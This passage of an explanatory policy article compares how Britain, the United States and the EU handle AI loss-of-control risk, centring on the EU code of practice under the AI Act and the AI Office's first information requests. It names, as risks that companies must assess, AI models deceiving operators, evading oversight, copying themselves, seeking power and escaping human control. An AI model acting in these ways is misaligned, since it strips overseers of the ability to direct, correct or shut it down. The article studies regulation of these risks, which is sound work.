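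But they attribute Britain's success to unusually high pay, fast hiring and a team that went to California to find candidates. A civilian regulator could do all of this, and the British institute was recruiting before it had "security" in its name. Technical skill also doesn't determine what an agency looks for. The NSA has many technical experts, but Executive Order 14409 asked it to decide which models had advanced cyber capabilities, not which ones might deceive their operators.

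The two sides are closer than they seem on whether military institutions should judge AI. Khlaaf and West want the armed forces to judge it by their traditional safety standards, and object to them adopting the AI industry's methods. A security agency could test for unintended aims and still insist on evidence that a system is safe for each specific military use.

### The EU's list of risks

The EU kept loss of control on its list without relying on a national security argument. Its code gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The safety chapter covers only the most advanced models. As CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains, companies that follow it must always assess four risks:

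- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control
- large-scale cyber-attacks
- harmful manipulation of large groups or important decision-makers

The code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This is broader than the definition in the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, which covers only cases where regaining control is nearly impossible. The code lists misalignment, deception and self-replication among the possible causes.

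The Future of Life Institute text bases the list on risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Security is only one of these grounds, so loss of control can qualify without resembling an enemy attack. Companies must also consider risks such as discrimination and environmental damage, which British and American officials had removed from their own work on AI risk. A Commission press release quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, also named chemical and biological weapons alongside "loss of control over the model".

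A company that follows the code can't work only on misuse. For each of the four risks, it has to describe how harm might happen, test the model and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must do this before selling the model in the EU, and it must report its reasoning to the Commission's AI Office. In the calculation, this means direct work can't fall to zero.

The code doesn't guarantee that direct work on loss of control will be good. It distinguishes capabilities, such as evading oversight, from propensities, such as a tendency to seek power. Companies must define their risk levels by capabilities, but including propensities is optional. A company could therefore base its limits for loss of control on whether a model can copy itself, and give little weight to whether it tends to do so.

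Signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine companies that break the Act's rules on general-purpose models. About three weeks later, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that in some of these requests the office asked how companies protect models against "physical, human and AI-related risks" and how outsiders test the models.

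It is unclear how many companies received the safety questions. Arab48 reported in October that the Commission was reviewing answers about safety and security from more than 30 companies, but Mondaq says the requests to more than 30 companies were about copyright and training data. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the EU had enough tools to handle AI systems that escape control. The requests don't imply that anyone broke the law, and the Commission hasn't named the recipients, so outsiders can't yet judge whether she is right.

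On the four checks, the EU names loss of control more clearly than Britain or the United States does, and companies that follow the code have to study it. Public reporting is weaker, because companies send the full reports to the AI Office and publish only summaries, and only where necessary. Companies must send the AI Office unredacted reports unless national security laws that apply to them require otherwise, so American secrecy rules could keep a test result from European regulators.
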